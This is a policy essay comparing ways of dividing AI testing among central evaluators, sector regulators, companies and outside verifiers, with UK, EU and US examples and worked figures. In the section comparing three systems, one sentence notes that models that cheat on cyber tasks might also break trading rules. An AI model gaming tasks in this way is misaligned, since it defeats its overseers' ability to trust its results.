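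The AI Security Institute does not want to become a regulator. Its staff write in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they are not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Ministers have asked the sector regulators to do more. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (January 2026), Kendall and Kyle asked 19 of them, including the MHRA, the FCA, Ofgem and the Legal Services Board, to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. A regulator could do both without doing any testing.

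The UK government may soon have more power over AI developers. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reads it more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. On this reading, a developer could be covered because an energy company uses its model.

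American model testing is largely voluntary. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House had not announced measures or a start date for its unpublished framework. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CAISI has apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Agencies such as the FDA keep their powers over their own fields, but outsiders cannot tell what test results those agencies will receive because the framework is secret.

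### The case for central testing

Narayan argues that the government needs its own experts because it cannot rely on AI companies alone to assess the risks of their models. He means frontier models and does not propose that the institute test hospital software. But similar reasons could support giving central evaluators a leading role in other testing. Specialists are scarce, developers will show an unreleased model to only a few outsiders, and a fault in a popular model reaches every sector.

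Suppose 200 hospitals use note-takers built on one model. The model has 10 faults that appear at every hospital, and each hospital has 3 more that come from its own settings and software. If we count each shared fault once per hospital, there are 2,600 problems. A central evaluator that finds 8 of the 10 model faults, and persuades the developer to fix them, removes 1,600 problems with one round of tests. Of the 1,000 that remain, 600 are local, and the evaluator could miss all of them however long it tests the model.

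A central team could also work inside the organisations that use AI. Narayan reports that two government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. This is a good precedent, but the departments all belong to one government, and a security specialist can recognise many flaws in code without knowing what the department does. A specialist who visits a hospital also has to learn how its nurses respond to alerts, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model alone.

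### The case for testing by sector

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends heavily on how people use a model. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so no test of the model alone can establish whether the email is safe. Their essay is mainly about misuse and does not propose a timetable of tests for regulators, but the point also applies to accidents. A risk score that is useful in MetroHealth's emergency department may be useless on another hospital's wards.

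The argument for testing by sector regulators is weaker for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as helping a novice to recover a virus, because no medicines or energy regulator is well placed to test for them. And if each of Britain's 19 regulators hired people to study the same few models, they would compete for scarce specialists and repeat one another's work.

Sector regulators could avoid much of that repetition by getting information about the model from a central body. Under Article 75 of the *EU AI Act*, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Article 88 also lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model's developer. The regulator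 could then concentrate on the hospital or bank where the system is used.

### Letting companies test and outsiders verify

Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026), a consultancy's submission to the British energy regulator, would leave most testing to the companies that use AI. A company would compare several lawful ways of setting up a system, with different models, permissions or rules for when a person steps in. It would then choose the one with the greatest value to consumers and the energy system, after allowing for possible harm and the costs of controls and operation.

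For important uses, Ofgem could ask for evidence on four matters:

- what the system improves, compared with the existing process
- which other set-ups the company considered, and why it rejected them
- how the system performs in use, including for different groups of customers
- how customers can correct an error or get redress

Frontier Economics adds that companies should test what a human reviewer changes, because having a reviewer doesn't show that the review works. It doesn't want Ofgem to set universal error rates or create a new testing regime before the evidence justifies one. The firm could gain business from its proposal, since consultancies like it advise companies on such decisions.

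Companies have a reason to judge their own systems leniently. The Kwinana error made money for Synergy at other people's expense, so a company that looked only at its profits would have counted it as a success. Frontier Economics accepts that a company should count harm to others even when it does not have to pay for that harm. Someone else still has to check that the company has done so. Companies can also run the right tests and then not act on the results, as Merrill Lynch and its parent bank did.

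Outside verifiers need not repeat all of a company's tests. Suppose a supplier claims that its chatbot gave wrong answers in 1% of 10,000 conversations. A verifier picks 300 of them at random and marks them again. She should find about three errors if the claim is right. If she finds nine, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one check in 200. She also needs to see how the supplier chose its questions, because re-marking the answers would not show whether the questions were unusually easy.

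Others want similar checks on the developers of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the British government plans to support methods of checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

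### Layers that pass findings to each other

In a layered approach, each body tests what it is best placed to examine, as Weidinger and colleagues recommend, and tells the others what it finds. The EU has adopted some procedures for this. When a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises, the Office must pass the relevant information to the national authority. A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the Office to look into it.

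Dividing testing into layers can leave gaps. An evaluator may find that a model often guesses, but assume that anyone building a legal product will connect it to a case database. The vendor connects it and assumes that lawyers will read the cases, while the lawyers assume that the vendor has tested the product. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often the finished product invents something.

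Passing findings along also takes time. The AI Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A shared list of who tests for each known fault would at least show which faults no one tests for. But it would not speed up the AI Office's answer, so a regulator also needs the power to restrict a system while it waits.

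The layered approach best fits the cases from the four sectors, because their causes ranged from a model's tendency to guess to old code on one server. But it is also the hardest to run, because it works only if each body gets the information it needs.

### From a model test to a sector's rules

Along with a score, a central evaluator can give a regulator the details that firms need to check for a fault themselves. Suppose it finds that a model usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A useful note to the FCA would give the model's version, the test conditions and a way for a bank to look for the same fault. For example, the bank could spend an afternoon asking its help desk 100 questions that the bank's documents do not answer.

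In October, the AI company Scale published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency that uses such a benchmark does not have to write its own questions, but it still has to decide what score is good enough for its purposes.

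In finance, British authorities have already turned a concern about models' abilities into advice for a whole sector. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They warned that current models can already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. From this they drew practical consequences for banks and other financial firms:

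- Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy.
- Firms should be able to find, rank and fix weaknesses in their software faster and in larger numbers.
- They should track the outside software and services connected to their networks, including open-source code.
- They should limit what an attacker could reach, and consider automated defences.
- They should be able to recover quickly from an attack.

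The statement shows that regulators can do this quickly without new legislation. But a footnote says it is "not intended to introduce new expectations", and it sets no measurable standard, such as how many days a bank has to fix a serious flaw. It also gives no test results to support its claim about the models, so a bank cannot tell which of its defences the models could defeat.

The FCA followed up in September with observations from firms, again without new rules. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms had told the FCA that models were most useful for cyber work when combined with specialist tools, limits on what the model could do, and people who could check its findings. A central evaluator could use this information because it describes the conditions in which firms run the models.

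Both documents concern attacks that AI makes easier, but the same approach would work for mistakes by a bank's own AI. If central tests showed that models tend to repeat information from outdated documents, the FCA could ask every bank with an AI help desk to test it each month on recently changed fees.

### What should regulators send back?

To act on an incident report, a central evaluator needs the input, the output, the correct answer, the model's version and instructions, and the number of times the model was used. Patients' records should stay in the hospital where possible. Staff could invent a case that triggers the same error and send that instead.

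Pooled reports can expose a shared fault quickly. Suppose ten companies sell scribes built on the same model, and each normally hears of one wrong drug name every two months. If an update to the model triples that rate, each company will typically hear of one or two in the next month. A company could easily dismiss this, since it would hear of two or more in about 9% of ordinary months. Together, the companies would expect 5 reports in an ordinary month and 15 in the month after the update. The chance of 15 or more in an ordinary month is about 1 in 4,400.

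Frontier Economics wants Ofgem to do something similar for energy, by looking for patterns across companies that share a model, a data source or a supplier.

Existing and planned reporting rules would miss much of this. The EU duty in Article 75 covers serious incidents, so a letter with a wrong drug name that harms nobody would probably not qualify. The British government is considering how to collect reports of near misses, but its main concerns are cyber attacks and AI that escapes human control. Reports of a scribe confusing two medicines would need a different scheme.

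### Who retests when the supplier updates the model?

Frontier Economics lists several events that could make a company review an AI system, including a material update to the model, a change in the system's permissions, repeated corrections by customers, and a failure at another company with the same supplier. It is difficult to judge whether an update is material, because a better average score can hide new errors.

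Suppose an old model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right. The new version fixes 40 of the 50 errors but gets 30 cases wrong that the old one had right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, and the developer can fairly call this an improvement. But the product will be worse for a clinic whose patients resemble those 30 cases, and its staff have had no reason to watch for these errors.

The company that sells the finished product is best placed to find most of these failures. It can run both versions of the model on the same cases and read every answer that changed from right to wrong. Hospitals then need to test only what depends on their own records and settings.

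Having the vendor retest each update, with only a short check at each hospital, could save many hours. If 500 hospitals each spent 20 hours retesting a product after each of four updates a year, they would spend 40,000 hours in total. If the vendor spent 500 hours on each update and every hospital did a two-hour local check, the total would be 6,000. A central evaluator should also retest after a major release, because people may no longer be using the model it tested.

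None of this works unless the developer announces the update and keeps the old version running for a while. Deployers could put both conditions in their contracts, but Stewart and colleagues found that small utilities have little power to make a vendor change its product, and a small clinic is probably in the same position. A regulator could require these terms for everyone.

Security fixes complicate this because delaying them is also risky. Under the May statement, firms should repair weaknesses more quickly, and one of the FCA's September questions is whether they can do so while managing the risks of the change itself. Knight Capital shows the harm a poorly checked installation can do. A firm could run a few essential tests before installing an urgent fix, finish the rest afterwards, and keep a way to return to the old version.

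### Who answers for a supplier's mistake?

Regulators usually hold the bank, hospital or energy company responsible for its AI, even if another company built the model. This gives patients and customers someone to complain to, but it can leave nobody with enough reason to fix a shared fault. Suppose a fault costs each of 100 energy companies £10,000 a year, and the supplier could fix it for £50,000. No single company would pay £50,000 to save £10,000. The supplier might not pay either, unless it had to compensate the companies for their combined loss of £1 million.

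Making the supplier pay for everything would also be wrong, because the supplier could not have prevented a loss caused by a customer's bad setting. Liability should depend on the cause, so contracts need to give both sides access to the logs.

Oxera, another economics consultancy, asked Ofgem in its response to clarify how accountability is divided between energy companies and their AI suppliers. It also proposed an "additionality test", under which energy rules would cover only risks specific to the energy market and would not repeat existing economy-wide rules. The proposal has merit, even though clients of such consultancies would welcome fewer rules, because a battery company, for example, should not have to prove twice that it protects customers' data.

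Duplicated rules need not lead to duplicated tests. If a bank has tested whether its help desk reveals customers' details, it can give the same results to its financial regulator and the data protection regulator. The additionality test could also remove a useful check if a general rule exists but nobody enforces it in energy. Ofgem would have to find out whether another body was actually looking for the fault before leaving it to that body.

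Energy UK, the industry's trade association, told Ofgem in *AI technical sandbox* (2026) that 12 months was too long for a pilot and suggested four 12-week pilots, each on a different theme. It also asked for a narrower focus and more detail on how Ofgem would protect confidential information. Energy UK's members would bear much of the burden of a slow scheme and would benefit from learning the pilots' lessons sooner.

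A 12-week pilot in summer would show little about a winter peak. Ofgem chose a 12-month pilot, which leaves time to test more than one season.

Doctors have a similar dispute with AI suppliers and hospitals. A November issue brief from the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and health care organisations, and objects to expecting doctors to prevent harm from software when so much about it is outside their control (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

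In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, the American Medical Association supported limits on doctors' liability for AI errors. The association represents doctors, but its argument is consistent with much of the evidence on human checks. A doctor who has one minute to review each note cannot reliably notice what an AI scribe left out. She can notice a drug she never prescribed, however, so removing all her responsibility would also remove a reason to read the note.

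### Uses that no regulator owns

Some people use AI where no sector regulator has authority over the product or the user. A tenant may ask a general chatbot whether a landlord can refuse a housing voucher, or a person without a lawyer may copy a case the chatbot invented into a court filing. New York's MyCity chatbot came from the city government, not from a regulated business.

The EU's AI Office is responsible for many general chatbots because the same company makes both the model and the product. But the Office enforces only the duties in the AI Act, and answering everyday legal questions about housing or tips is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. The Office could therefore supervise a chatbot whose legal advice no one is required to test for accuracy.

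A central evaluator would be a sensible default tester for uses that no regulator is responsible for. It could collect common questions about law, health and public services, keep those with checkable answers, and publish how often each major chatbot gets them wrong. The AI Security Institute already runs studies with members of the public, so it has some experience with the methods. The evaluator would first need to know which uses no regulator covers. The 19 British regulators could use the yearly reports that ministers have asked for to list any they come across.

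Central testing would not stop anyone from offering a bad product. If a chatbot did poorly in testing, the evaluator would have to rely on publicity or on a consumer protection body with legal powers.

### Three systems compared

The four approaches lead to quite different tests for a chatbot that advises patients, a program that bids for a battery, and a legal research tool.

| Approach | Patient chatbot | Battery bidder | Legal research tool |
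|---|---|---|---|
| Central testing leads | The evaluator recruits members of the public to try it | The evaluator lacks the market data and may find no frontier model inside | The evaluator measures how often the model guesses |
| Sector testing leads | The medical regulator tests it, if it counts as a device | The energy regulator compares offers with costs and stored energy | Legal regulators license people and have no general power over the product |
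| Companies test, outsiders verify | The developer runs a trial and an independent team marks a sample again | The owner replays past prices and an auditor feeds in wrong ones | The vendor looks up every citation and an outsider repeats a sample |
| Layered | The evaluator tests conversations and the medical regulator sets the limits | The energy regulator does nearly all of it | The evaluator, vendor and courts share what they find |

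Central evaluators should do much of the testing for the patient chatbot. The product is much the same for everyone, and the Oxford trial suggests that its main failures arise in ordinary conversation, which an evaluator can reproduce at little expense. A medical regulator should decide how many missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable, because that is a judgement about patients more than about software. In the EU, the chatbot's supervisor could depend on how its maker describes it. If the same company makes the model and sells the chatbot for general information, the AI Office supervises it. If the company claims that the chatbot diagnoses illness, it probably becomes a medical device, and national authorities supervise it instead.

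The energy regulator should test the battery bidding program. A central evaluator could not judge an offer without knowing the battery's charge, the state of the market and the rules on costs. The owner should test the program too, but the Kwinana figures suggest that its incentives are too weak for it to be the only tester. Central evaluators' findings would be more relevant if a language model made the trades, since models that cheat on cyber tasks might also break trading rules. The EU's high-risk category for electricity concerns safety, so a program that only sets prices would probably fall outside it.

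It is hardest to decide who should test the legal research tool, because its errors can come from the model, the vendor's search software or a lawyer who does not read the cases. Verified testing by vendors looks most promising. An outside team could repeat the Stanford study's questions every year and add new ones, and courts could send the team the false citations they find.

The EU classifies AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, with duties starting in December 2027. The same tool would probably not be high-risk when used in a law firm, but if a vendor sells one product to both, law firms would also benefit from the tests it has to run for judges.
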